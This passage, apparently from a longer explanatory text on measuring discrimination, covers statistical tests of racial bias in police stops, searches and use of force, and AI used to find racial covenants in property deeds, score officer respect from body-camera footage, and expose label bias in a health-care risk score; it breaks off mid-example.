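The Stanford Open Policing Project filed public records requests with all 50 state patrol agencies and more than 100 city police departments, and received 255 million records. Its main analysis, published in 2020, covers about 95 million stops of white, Black and Hispanic drivers by 21 state patrols and 35 city departments between 2011 and 2018.

Many state agencies sent no data usable for comparing races. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017), the project's early paper on the state agencies, gives the reasons. Seven agencies didn't reply or didn't disclose whether they collected the data. Nine had no electronic records or couldn't send them, and three kept electronic records without the driver's race. Another 11 sent data too incomplete to use, which left 20 states with usable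 data.

Officers often record a driver's race from their own impression, which is sometimes wrong. Texas state troopers had labeled many Hispanic drivers as white. Only 37% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames were recorded as Hispanic in Texas, compared with 70% in Colorado and 79% in Arizona. The project relabeled about 1.9 million Texas stops. Stop records also omit what officers said to drivers, which researchers have begun to study from body-camera footage.

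### Comparing stops with population

The simplest test, benchmarking, compares each group's stops with its population. In an average year, city police made 20 stops for every 100 Black residents, 14 for every 100 white residents and 9 for every 100 Hispanic residents. State patrols made 10, 7 and 5 stops, respectively.

These figures are weak evidence of bias because residents are the wrong comparison group. Many drivers don't live where the police stop them. The right group would be people who drive past the police and break traffic laws, but nobody has a count of them. The gap in the city figures would arise without any bias if Black residents drove 43% more miles than white residents. Comparing stops with residents can also hide bias. If Hispanic residents drive much less than white residents, the police could stop Hispanic drivers unfairly often and still make fewer stops per Hispanic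 resident than per white resident.

Some researchers have looked for better benchmarks. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) lists several, including drivers caught by radar or cameras and drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes. The not-at-fault drivers should be roughly a random sample of people on the road. These benchmarks give a better estimate of who is driving, but they still leave out much of what an officer sees. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of whether a driver is evasive.

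### The veil of darkness

In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway proposed a test for racial bias in traffic stops that doesn't require a count of the drivers on the road. Officers can see a driver's race more easily in daylight than in the dark. If they use race to decide whom to stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than after dark.

Because different people drive at different hours, an analyst can compare stops made in daylight and in darkness at the same time of day. For example, 7 p.m. is dark in winter and light in summer. The Open Policing researchers did this for Texas in three 15-minute windows between 7:00 and 7:45 p.m., leaving out the half hour or so between sunset and full darkness. In all three windows, the Black share of stopped drivers dropped after dusk.

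Traffic also changes with the seasons, so for their main estimate the researchers used only the weeks around the start and end of daylight saving time, when the light at a given hour changes abruptly. After adjusting for time and place, they found that the odds that a stopped driver was Black were about 3% lower after dark for state patrols and 4% lower for city police. If 20% of the drivers city police stopped in daylight were Black, the share after dark would be about 19.4%.

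The drop is small, but with so many stops it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its size doesn't reliably measure the amount of bias. Street lights let officers see some drivers at night, which shrinks the difference between light and dark. Broken tail lights are easier to notice at night, so they could cancel out part of the drop if they are more common on Black drivers' cars. The drop could also overstate bias if daylight affects how people of different races drive. The researchers left Hispanic drivers out of this test because their ethnicity isn't always apparent even in daylight.

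### Whether searches find anything

After stopping a driver, an officer may decide to search the car for drugs or weapons. Eight state patrols and six city departments supplied enough information to study this decision.

| | White drivers | Black drivers | Hispanic drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State patrols: share searched | 1.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| State patrols: searches that found contraband | 32.0% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
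| City police: share searched | 3.9% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| City police: searches that found contraband | 18.2% | 13.9% | 11.0% |

Officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers about twice as often as white drivers. This could be bias, or these drivers might carry contraband more often. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to distinguish between these explanations. He argued that if officers apply the same standard to everyone, their searches should succeed equally often in every group, even if one group carries more contraband. The share of searches that find something is called the hit rate, which is 100% minus the false discovery rate. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search that group on weaker evidence.

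According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), the outcome test has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination. The test suggests bias against Hispanic drivers in the Open Policing data, but the evidence for Black drivers is more ambiguous because their hit rates are closer to those of white drivers.

### Why hit rates can mislead

The outcome test can fail when the risk of carrying contraband is distributed differently within each group. Suppose police stop 1,000 white drivers and 1,000 Black drivers, and officers know exactly how likely each driver is to have contraband. They search white drivers whose chance is at least 20%, but Black drivers whose chance is at least 10%.

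| Chance of having contraband | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 850, no searches | 900, no searches |
| 10% | 50, no searches | 50 searches, 5 finds |
| 30% | 100 searches, 30 finds | None |
| 60% | None | 50 searches, 30 finds |
| Hit rate | 30 of 100 (30%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

The officers discriminate against Black drivers by searching 50 who have a 10% chance of carrying contraband while not searching 50 white drivers with the same chance. A comparison of search rates doesn't show this bias, because officers search 10% of each group. The outcome test wrongly suggests bias against white drivers, because searches of them succeed less often.

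The hit rate is an average over everyone the officers search, and the 50 Black drivers with a 60% chance raise it. But the double standard affects only drivers at the margin, whom officers are barely willing to search. This is called the problem of infra-marginality, because people well inside the margin distort the comparison.

The outcome test can also indicate bias where there is none. Simoiu and colleagues imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is above 10%, whatever their race, their hit rate will be 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. Because the rate is lower for Black drivers, the test would indicate bias against them.

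### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues built the threshold test to estimate how much suspicion officers require before they search someone. It assumes that each search happens in three steps:

1. The officer judges the probability, *p*, that the driver has contraband. Within each racial group in each department, *p* follows a curve with its own average and spread.
2. The officer searches the driver if *p* is at least *t*, the department's threshold for that race.
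3. The search finds contraband with probability *p*.

The search rate is then the share of drivers for whom *p* is at least *t*, and the hit rate is the average of *p* among those drivers. A lower threshold for one group means officers search its members on less evidence.

The records give only two numbers for each group in each department, a search rate and a hit rate, but the model has three unknowns: the average, the spread and the threshold. Simoiu and colleagues show that a group with a search rate of 64% and a hit rate of 44% could face a threshold of 35% or 25%, depending on the spread.

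To get around this, they assume that the average and the spread each combine a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this cuts the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, which is fewer than the 800 observed rates. The model also pulls estimates for departments with few stops toward the state average.

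They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share searched | 3.1% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Hit rate | 32% | 29% | 19% | 26% |
| Estimated threshold | 15% | 7% | 6% | 13% |

Officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much suspicion as they required to search white drivers. The outcome test also suggests bias against Asian drivers, but the level of suspicion officers required to search them was close to the level for white drivers.

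In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test gave opposite results. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. The outcome test therefore indicated bias against white drivers. The threshold test indicated bias against Black drivers, because it estimated that officers searched them at a 6% chance of finding contraband, compared with 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that more Black drivers had contraband in plain view, which would raise their hit rate even if officers applied a lower threshold to them. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers, and 52% of such searches found contraband. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test is probably right about Raleigh but say it is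 hard to be sure.

The Open Policing researchers ran a faster version of the test on their own data. For city police, they estimated thresholds of 10.0% for white drivers, 5.0% for Black drivers and 4.6% for Hispanic drivers. For state patrols, the figures were 20.9%, 16.0% and 13.9%. These thresholds are stronger evidence of bias against Black drivers than the hit rates are.

The test's results still depend on the model, since search and hit rates alone can't determine the thresholds. A legitimate policy can also look like bias. If officers search more readily in some neighborhoods than in others within the same area of analysis, or suspect some drivers of carrying larger quantities of contraband, thresholds may differ by race without any double standard. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) objects that the test requires considerable statistical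 knowledge, which puts off people with less technical training.

The project also examined what happened when Colorado and Washington legalized recreational marijuana at the end of 2012, which removed a common reason for searches. Search rates fell substantially in both states but did not drop sharply in 12 states that had not legalized the drug. Over the next year, police in the two states searched about a third fewer drivers who turned out to have nothing illegal. But they still searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers, and on less evidence.

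### People who never enter the record

The project's outcome and threshold tests, like Jung and colleagues' comparison of frisks in New York, include only people the police had already stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that analyzing only these people can hide bias in what officers do after a stop, including their use of force. If officers stop minority people for trivial reasons but white people only for serious ones, the two groups in the records aren't comparable.

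In a hypothetical example, officers encounter 200 white people and 200 minority people. Half of each group are involved in something serious, and the other half are doing something trivial. Officers stop everyone involved in something serious, but they stop people doing something trivial only if they belong to a minority.

| | White people | Minority people |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases | 100 stops, force in 10 | 100 stops, force in 15 |
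| Trivial cases | 100 encounters, no stops | 100 stops, force in 2 |
| Force as a share of recorded stops | 10 of 100 (10%) | 17 of 200 (8.5%) |
| Force as a share of all encounters | 10 of 200 (5%) | 17 of 200 (8.5%) |

An analyst who has only the stop records will find that officers use force slightly less often against minority people, even though they use it 50% more often against them in comparable serious cases. Discrimination also produces trivial stops of minority people, which lower the average rate of force against them and make the police look fair.

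If the analyst knows how many of the minority stops would not have happened to a white person, the correction is simple. Let *M* and *W* be the rates of force in recorded stops of minority and white people, and let *ρ* be the share of minority stops that happened only because of race. The effect of race on force, among the minority people whom officers stopped, is then:

effect = (*M* − *W*) + *ρW*

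In the example, this is (8.5% − 10%) + 0.5 × 10%, or 3.5 percentage points. Counting cases gives the same answer. Officers used force against 17 of the 200 minority people and would have used it against 10 if those people had been white, a difference of 7 in 200.

The correction rests on assumptions about encounters that the records don't cover:

- Officers never use force without recording a stop.
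- They never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person go.
- Officers are at least as likely to use force in cases where they would stop anyone as in cases where they would stop only minority people.
- Once the analyst has adjusted for recorded circumstances such as place and time, officers meet white and minority people in similar situations.

Knox and colleagues applied the method to records of about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had earlier used to study police use of force. They took *ρ* from other research. One study of stops and earlier arrests implied that 32% of the stops of Black people were due to race. Another found that stops produced evidence of the suspected crime for 3.8% of white people and 2.5% of Black people. For stops due to race to explain that gap, they would have to make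 up at least 34% of the stops of Black people. Infra-marginality could distort this second estimate because it comes from an outcome test, but the two different methods gave similar results.

New York police used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times in those years, counting everything from laying hands on someone to using pepper spray. Taken at face value, the records imply that about 10% of these incidents would not have happened if the person had been white. With the correction, the share is 39%. Knox and colleagues later published a corrigendum and an erratum about a table that breaks the results down by type of force.

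### Replies to Knox and colleagues

*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) accepts that the records are biased but argues for estimating the effect of race across all encounters. Even a correct estimate for people whom the police stopped doesn't measure that effect. Bayes' rule lets an analyst compare the two groups' risks of force per encounter without knowing how likely an encounter is to become a stop. The analyst multiplies the ratio of minority to white risk per stop by the ratio of minority to white stops, then divides by the ratio of minority to white encounters. In the example, this is 0.85 × 2 ÷ 1, or 1.7, which matches the 17 uses of force against minority people and 10 against white people. The analyst still needs outside data on the racial mix of the people whom officers encounter. A reanalysis of the New York records with this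 method also found that analysts who ignore which encounters become stops can severely underestimate minority people's risk.

Other researchers would narrow the question to what happens after a stop, an approach described in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024). In the example, an analyst would then compare only the serious cases, find that officers used force in 15% of one group's and 10% of the other's, and detect the bias. But that requires records that separate serious cases from trivial ones. Knox and colleagues doubt that police records can do this, because an officer's suspicion or sense of threat influences both the stop and the use of force, and officers write the reports. The narrower question also leaves out the harm of the trivial stops, which a white person would never have experienced.

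*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) accepts the correction for biased stops but questions the assumption that officers meet white and minority people in similar situations. Suppose one officer uses force in 20% of stops and another in 10%, and neither takes race into account. If 60 of the first officer's 100 stops and 40 of the second officer's 100 involve minority people, together they use force against 16% of the minority people they stop and 14% of the white people. The gap arises only because the officer who uses force more often also stops more minority people.

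Leavitt and colleagues measured how much of this it would take to overturn a finding of discrimination in New York. They compared stops of men and boys aged 17 to 26 that matched on place, time and other circumstances. The raw gap in the use of force was 2.3 percentage points. They then added the missing white encounters, all without force, and let the odds of meeting a minority person vary among encounters in the same setting.

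Research used by Knox and colleagues suggests that a third of encounters would lead to a stop only if the person belonged to a minority. If so, the finding of discrimination stops being statistically significant once the odds of meeting a minority person in an encounter differ by a factor of about 1.33 between officers on similar patrols. That is a modest difference, such as between a 50% chance and a 57% chance. Census data suggest that 77% of the encounters took place in settings with enough variation between blocks to allow a difference this large.

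This weakens the 39% estimate but doesn't show that officers treat people equally. Leavitt and colleagues show what would follow if patrols differed in this way, but they have no evidence that patrols did. Even when the assumed difference is large enough that the result is no longer statistically significant, most of the values consistent with the data still indicate discrimination. Training and rules on force make sense if officers respond to race, but a department would need to change who patrols where if the cause is that its roughest officers patrol the blocks with the most minority residents.

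### Newer tests of the decision to stop

*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) combines the threshold test with the veil-of-darkness test. Earlier researchers had run the threshold test separately on stops made in daylight and in the dark. When Yuan and Ye did this with New York data, they estimated very different distributions of risk for the same racial group before and after dusk. Such differences are implausible if, as the veil-of-darkness test assumes, the people on the street stay much the same and only the light changes.

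Their version assumes that each group's distribution of risk is the same in daylight and in the dark, and requires each group's threshold to be no higher in the dark than in daylight. They tested it on simulated data from 50 precincts with known bias. It identified more of the biased precincts than the standard test did, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The simulation followed the same rules as the new test, which gave the test an advantage. On 146,491 real stops from 2008 to 2012, both tests indicated that police favored white people, and the new test flagged some additional disparities.

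One of the test's assumptions is doubtful. Yuan and Ye argue that if every group's threshold falls at night, the thresholds must also move closer together, as they should when officers can't see race. But thresholds of 20% and 18% could fall to 19% and 10%, which would widen the gap. The test also uses census figures to estimate who is on the street, which brings back the benchmark problem.

The results also cast some doubt on the veil of darkness test. In some brightly lit precincts, estimated bias fell a good deal at night even though visibility hardly changed. In the darkest precincts, where the theory predicts the largest drop, it fell little or not at all. Yuan and Ye think that police practices change at night for other reasons. If so, researchers can't assume that a difference between day and night is due only to whether officers could see a person's race.

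Machine learning can also help with the older approach of adjusting for differences between places. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) does this for stop and search in London, where neighborhoods differ in their demographics, wealth and policing priorities. Adjusting for more factors makes comparisons fairer, but if an analysis covers only people whom the police stopped, adjustment cannot supply the missing data on people they let pass.

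### Counting everyone an officer sees

Knox and colleagues suggest using highway speed cameras to count the drivers missing from stop records. Researchers would take a random sample of all passing cars and match their license plates to police records to find out which drivers officers stopped and what happened next. The cameras would also capture much of what an officer could see before a stop, including the car's speed and condition, the weather and the driver's apparent race. Once researchers knew the stop rates for minority and white drivers, they would not have to guess how many stops were due to race. In the example, multiplying each group's rate of force per stop by its chance of being stopped gives an overall chance of force of 8.5% for minority people and 5% for white people.

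Pedestrians are harder to count. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* emphasizes the importance of mobility data, which track where people go instead of where they live. Knox and Mummolo report in *New Data Fill Long-Standing Gaps in the Study of Policing* (2025) that some of the missing information is becoming available.

Even a complete count of encounters would depend on where commanders sent their officers. If commanders send more patrols to Black neighborhoods, Black residents will face more stops even when every officer treats everyone alike. Knox and colleagues leave these deployment decisions out of their estimates, and the Open Policing tests don't measure them either.

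## Using AI to read property deeds and police camera footage

The tax and traffic-stop studies used records that already had a separate entry for each fact. But institutions also keep far more text and recorded speech than anyone could read or listen to, and AI can now search it for discrimination. Some property deeds openly exclude people by race, so a model only has to find the clause. Police camera footage is harder to use because a model has to score something people can disagree about, such as how respectfully an officer spoke.

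### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

A racial covenant is a clause in a deed that bars people of certain races from buying, renting or living on a property. It usually binds every later owner. Covenants became common in the US after the Supreme Court struck down racial zoning in 1917. The Court made them unenforceable in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), and Congress banned them in 1968, but they remain in property records. In 2021 California passed Assembly Bill 1466, which requires all 58 counties to find and redact them while keeping the originals for reference.

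Santa Clara County has 84 million pages of property records. In late 2022 two employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. At a minute per page, one person reading around the clock would need almost 160 years to finish the archive. Los Angeles County hired a company to do the same job for $8 million over seven years. *AI for scaling legal reform* (Surani, Suzgun et al., 2026) describes how Santa Clara instead worked with RegLab, a Stanford research group, to automate the search.

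The project processed 7.2 million pages from before 1980. The researchers avoided later records because they contain Social Security numbers. Their analysis starts in 1902, because clerks wrote earlier deeds by hand and no available software could transcribe them well. The search has five steps:

1. Text-recognition software converts a scanned page into text.
2. A language model decides whether the text contains a racial covenant and copies out the clause.
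3. The copy sometimes differs slightly from the original, so a matching program finds the closest passage and draws a box around it on the scan.
4. A second language model picks out the name, book and page of the map that the deed cites. Software then looks up the map in the county surveyor's records to locate the property.
5. The county recorder's staff review the result, and the county's lawyers decide whether to approve the redaction.

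### How accurately the model finds covenants

A simple keyword search flags text that isn't a covenant, since "white" is usually a surname or part of a street name, and it misses covenants when the text-recognition software misreads "Caucasian" as "Caucian." To train a better detector, the researchers and a labeling company marked the covenants on 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and from counties in Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. They used 80% of these pages to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download, and tested five methods on the other 739.

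In the table, precision is the share of flagged pages that contain a covenant, and recall is the share of pages containing a covenant that are flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% |
| Keyword search that tolerates misspellings | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | 99.3% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% | 99.4% |

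GPT-3.5 is now long out of date, and current general-purpose models might not need the extra training.

The researchers had chosen many of the labeled pages because they contained racial terms or an earlier version of the model had flagged them, so about 70% of the test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 in the archive. The fine-tuned model raised no false alarms on the 220 or so test pages without a covenant. But a model with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have about a one in three chance of doing the same, and across 7.2 million pages it would raise 36,000 false alarms, four times the number of covenants the project found.

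The researchers therefore checked the model's work on the archive. It had wrongly flagged some clauses from the 1970s that banned racial discrimination, because its training had included nothing like them. In more than 90% of these errors, the model's confidence was below 75%, while no known covenant scored that low. The researchers discarded every flagged page below 75%, then checked a random 200 of the remaining pages and found two mistakes.

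Missed covenants are much harder to count. Legal review doesn't reveal them, because the lawyers see only what the model flags. If the model missed 5% of covenants, someone reading unflagged pages at random would find roughly one missed covenant in every 16,000 pages. The 89,000 pages that county staff had already read would make a better test.

The model may also miss covenants against some groups more often than others. The researchers found their first training pages by searching for terms such as "Negro," "Mongolian" and "Asiatic," so the model probably saw few covenants against groups that were targeted less often. It found a 1907 deed that excluded Italians, Portuguese and Spaniards, but the recall figure covers all covenants together, so it can't show differences between groups. Covenants that don't mention race are even harder to find. The study's 2025 preprint, also titled *AI for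 Scaling Legal Reform*, cites a Detroit covenant against buyers who "would be injurious to the locality," which Michigan's highest court accepted in 1927 as a ban on Black residents.

### The cost of the search

Running the fine-tuned model on all 7.2 million pages took about a week and cost $356. The same job would have cost $18,768 with GPT-3.5. A person reading a page a minute would need 120,000 hours, which would cost about $1.9 million at California's minimum wage.

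The $356 covers only the model's computing costs. Text recognition took another 12 days on four powerful graphics processors, and the county also had to pay for legal review. Even so, the saving is large enough that a legislature can reasonably ask more of counties. Washington State considered requiring local governments to search their own records, but dropped the idea after hearing how much staff time it would take.

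### What the deeds revealed

The model found about 8,600 deeds with racial covenants, recorded between 1907 and 1974. The researchers located 82% of the properties to within a few blocks, checked 50 of those locations by hand, and found no errors.

Ten developers were responsible for about a third of the covenants. One of them, Thomas Herschbach, put covenants in 169 deeds. Local histories describe him as a prominent builder who donated a church roof. The researchers argue that such developers had a choice, since most deeds in the county had no covenant and the developer Joseph Eichler later refused to use covenants.

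In 1925, while the city of San Jose owned Oak Hill Cemetery, the cemetery began selling plots reserved for "the human dead of the Caucasian race." Historians usually describe covenants as a private substitute for the racial zoning that governments could no longer impose, but these covenants were on city property. According to the preprint, covenants in the county excluded Black people as often as Asian people, although the 1930 census counted 536 Black residents and more than 5,000 Chinese and Japanese residents. The number of new covenants fell by nearly 75% after *Shelley*, but some sellers kept adding them through the 1950s and 1960s, even though no court would enforce them.

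The number of deeds understates how many homes had covenants, because a single document could cover a whole neighborhood. For the preprint, the researchers counted the lots on old subdivision maps and found that 412 documents covered 18,871 lots. After adding smaller covenants and removing duplicates, they had 24,522 lots. The 1950 census counted 92,315 homes in the county, so about one in four had a covenant. The 2026 article, which covers two million more pages, raises the estimate to one in three.

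Both estimates compare lots with homes, but a lot doesn't always correspond to one home. Some lots stayed empty and some covenants expired, which would make the true share lower. Other lots held several homes, which would make it higher. The researchers think undercounting is the bigger problem.

A covenant is unusually direct evidence of discrimination because it puts disparate treatment in writing, and anyone who doubts the model can read the clause. However, it doesn't show how many buyers it kept out or how much it contributed to later segregation. The researchers hope their map will help answer those questions.

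### What California counties have done since

Santa Clara County's lawyers have confirmed more than 5,200 of the covenants. The Stanford Daily reported in *Stanford researchers use AI to map racial covenants within Santa Clara County* (2024) that the county still had to search the handwritten deeds and everything recorded after 1980. Surani and colleagues have published a map of the covenants on their project page and released their model for other governments to use.

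RegLab has since worked with San Francisco, Yolo County and researchers in Nevada, and says the model needed no further training there. Yolo County (2026) announced in March that it had modified 1,172 documents affecting about 8,187 parcels of land, but did not say how much of the search it had automated. Guzman-Lopez (2026) reported in October, in *Racist language may still lurk in your property documents*, that the work is unfinished statewide.

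Some people object to the redactions because covenants are unenforceable and the money might do more good if governments spent it on housing reform. The legal scholar Carol Rose has compared removing covenants from the record to Stalin deleting a rival from history. California largely addresses Rose's objection by requiring counties to keep the originals, and the search has made the history of covenants much easier to study.

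### Measuring respect in Oakland traffic stops

*Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) used body-camera footage from Oakland, California, to compare how officers spoke to Black and white drivers. The sample covered 981 stops in April 2014, of 682 Black and 299 white drivers, and included 245 officers and 36,738 utterances, each a single turn in the conversation.

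The researchers first asked 70 people to rate a sample of 414 utterances, with at least ten people rating each one. Raters read an officer's words and what the driver had said just before, with names removed and no mention of the driver's race. They judged how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was, on scales from 1 to 4. The average rating for respect was 0.23 points lower when the driver was Black, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.34.

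The five ratings overlapped, so the researchers reduced them to two independent scores, Respect and Formality. They then used linear regression, which is far simpler than a language model, to predict each score from features of the officer's language. Apologies, thanks and phrases such as "drive safe" raise the Respect score. Phrases such as "my man," orders to keep hands on the wheel, and stumbles such as "that- that's" lower it.

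Finally, the researchers scored all 36,738 utterances. Officers spoke more respectfully to white drivers, even after the researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the officer's race, whether there was a search, and whether the stop ended in a warning, citation or arrest. The standardized coefficient for race was 0.05 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08). This effect is small, similar to that of receiving a citation (0.04) and smaller than that of a search (0.08).

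White drivers were 57% more likely than Black drivers to hear an officer make a remark that ranked in the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely than white drivers to hear one in the least respectful tenth.

The researchers tested several other explanations:

- **Seriousness of the offense:** Oakland officers rated the severity of the offense in 869 stops, and adjusting for it made little difference.
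- **Location:** Neither the local crime rate nor the density of businesses had a significant effect on respect.
- **Searches and arrests:** The gap remained among the 781 stops that involved neither.
- **A few rude officers:** Among the 90 officers who stopped drivers of both races, the differences followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, with no small group responsible for the gap.

If officers search Black drivers more readily and speak less respectfully when they search, adjusting for searches could hide part of the racial gap in respect, as controlling for education would have done in *Griggs*.

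### Whether the respect score is equally accurate for both groups

The Respect model explains only about 26% of the variation in the human ratings, but the raters also disagreed with one another. The model's typical error was 0.840, almost the same as the 0.842 for an average rater compared with the others. Its score for any one remark is therefore rough, but random errors mostly cancel out across thousands of remarks.

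Errors that differ by race don't cancel out, however much footage the researchers use:

measured gap = true gap + (average error for white drivers − average error for Black drivers)

Suppose officers say "my man" mostly to Black drivers, who take it as friendly. The model would score it as disrespectful and report a gap that the drivers didn't experience. The most direct check would be to compare the model's scores with the human ratings separately for the 312 rated utterances to Black drivers and the 102 to white drivers. The accuracy figures above combine the two groups, so they can't show whether the model's errors differ by the driver's race.

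Voigt and colleagues' other results offer some reassurance that the gap in respect is real. The human ratings showed a gap before any model was used. Officers were equally formal with both groups, which makes it less likely that the model mistook casual speech for disrespect. The results also held when the researchers removed speech stumbles and orders about hands from the model.

But the human ratings could be biased too. The raters were 25 years old on average. They read transcripts, so they couldn't hear whether an officer sounded warm or sarcastic, and they might have guessed a driver's race from the driver's words. The transcribers could see many of the drivers in the video, which might have affected how they wrote down slang or hesitation. In *What body cameras reveal about respect and race*, Camp points to a 2021 study by several of the same researchers that examined racial disparities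 in officers' tone of voice.

The sample includes only 68% of the 1,440 stops of Black and white drivers that month, and the missing stops may differ from those included. Any bias in whom officers stop also affects which conversations the cameras record.

Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that drivers' behavior might explain some of the difference. It probably can't explain all of it, because the gap was already present in the first 5% of the conversation, before most drivers had said much. The gap then grew, as officers' respect increased faster toward white drivers than toward Black drivers. The study provides good evidence that Oakland officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers, but it doesn't establish why.

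Outsiders can only partly check the police footage research, whereas they can check a covenant against the original deed. The Stanford NLP Group's *PNAS 2017 Replication Code and Data* lets anyone rerun the main calculations, but the footage is private, so outsiders can't compare the transcripts with what officers said.

### An officer's first 45 words

*Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct* (Rho, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) looked at whether the start of a stop signals how it will end. The researchers analyzed 577 stops of Black drivers in a medium-sized US city, which they won't name for privacy reasons (Greenfieldboyce, 2023). They called a stop escalated if the officer searched, handcuffed or arrested the driver, which happened in 81 stops. Officers found nothing incriminating in 62 of the 76 searches.

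The main result came from two human assistants rather than AI. Without knowing how each stop had ended, they counted how often the officer took actions such as greeting the driver, giving a reason for the stop or issuing an order. They used only the officer's first 45 words, which took about 27 seconds on average. The researchers excluded nine stops in which those words revealed the outcome, for example by mentioning an arrest, and two in which officers used force.

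In escalated stops, 38% of officers gave no reason for the stop in their opening words, compared with 15% in other stops. Officers began with an order in 22% of escalated stops and 8% of the others. After adjustment for local crime rates, the officer's race and sex, and other factors, each additional order was associated with 29% higher odds of escalation, and each statement of a reason with 52% lower odds.

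The researchers also trained language models to predict escalation from the same 45 words. The best model was right 71% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of escalated and ordinary stops, where random guessing would get 50%. This shows that the words help predict escalation, but the accuracy is too low to judge individual stops. If the model were equally accurate for both kinds of stop, it would correctly flag 57 of the 81 escalated stops in the study and wrongly flag 145 of the other 496.

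The researchers played clips of officers' opening words, with the driver's voice masked, to 188 Black men, who noticed the same pattern. They expected a search, handcuffing or arrest 85% of the time when the officer gave an order and no reason, compared with 37% when the officer gave a reason and no order.

This study can't show that officers speak differently to Black and white drivers, because it left out white drivers. Fewer than 1% of the white drivers stopped that month had an escalated outcome, compared with 15% of Black drivers, so there were too few escalated stops of white drivers to compare.

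The study also doesn't show that harsh opening words cause escalation. An officer may start with an order because he has already decided to search the car. Rho and colleagues point out that officers recorded 94% of the stops as traffic violations, and that no driver in an escalated stop refused to follow an order or answer a question in the opening moments. But officers can use a broken taillight as a pretext for investigating someone, and neither the footage nor the stop form records the officer's motive. Researchers could test for cause by training randomly chosen officers to begin by explaining the stop, then comparing how often their stops and other officers' stops escalate.

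## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run care management programs that offer patients with complex health problems help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to score patients and find the ones likely to benefit most. By industry estimates in 2019, such software scored about 200 million people in the US each year.

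*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

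Researchers call this problem label bias, because a model's target is also called its label. It arises when the target differs from what the institution cares about, and differs more for some groups than for others. The hospital didn't have the separate problem of selective labels, because it knew what every patient's care had cost. Checking patients at random, as the IRS does with tax returns, would only have produced more cost figures.

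### The score and the hospital's records

The study used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for older people.

The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment in the program. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

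Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings from the hospital's medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

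### What the simulated increase means

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff. The researchers estimated that this share would rise to 46.5% if the gap in health disappeared. They calculated this by swapping white patients above the cutoff with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick.

The 46.5% shows how large the gap was, but a better model probably wouldn't reach it. The swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which aren't available when a model makes its predictions. They also brought in only Black patients, whereas a hospital selecting purely on health would also bring in some sick white patients from below the cutoff. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of its highest-ranked patients were Black.

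### How equally sick patients get different scores

Suppose two patients both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and asthma. Patient A sees several specialists. Patient B can't easily take time off work and misses most appointments. The model was trained on data from earlier patients, in which people who cost a lot one year tended to cost a lot the next. The hospital enrolls anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000.

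| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Cost last year | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Predicted cost this year | $12,000 | $7,000 |
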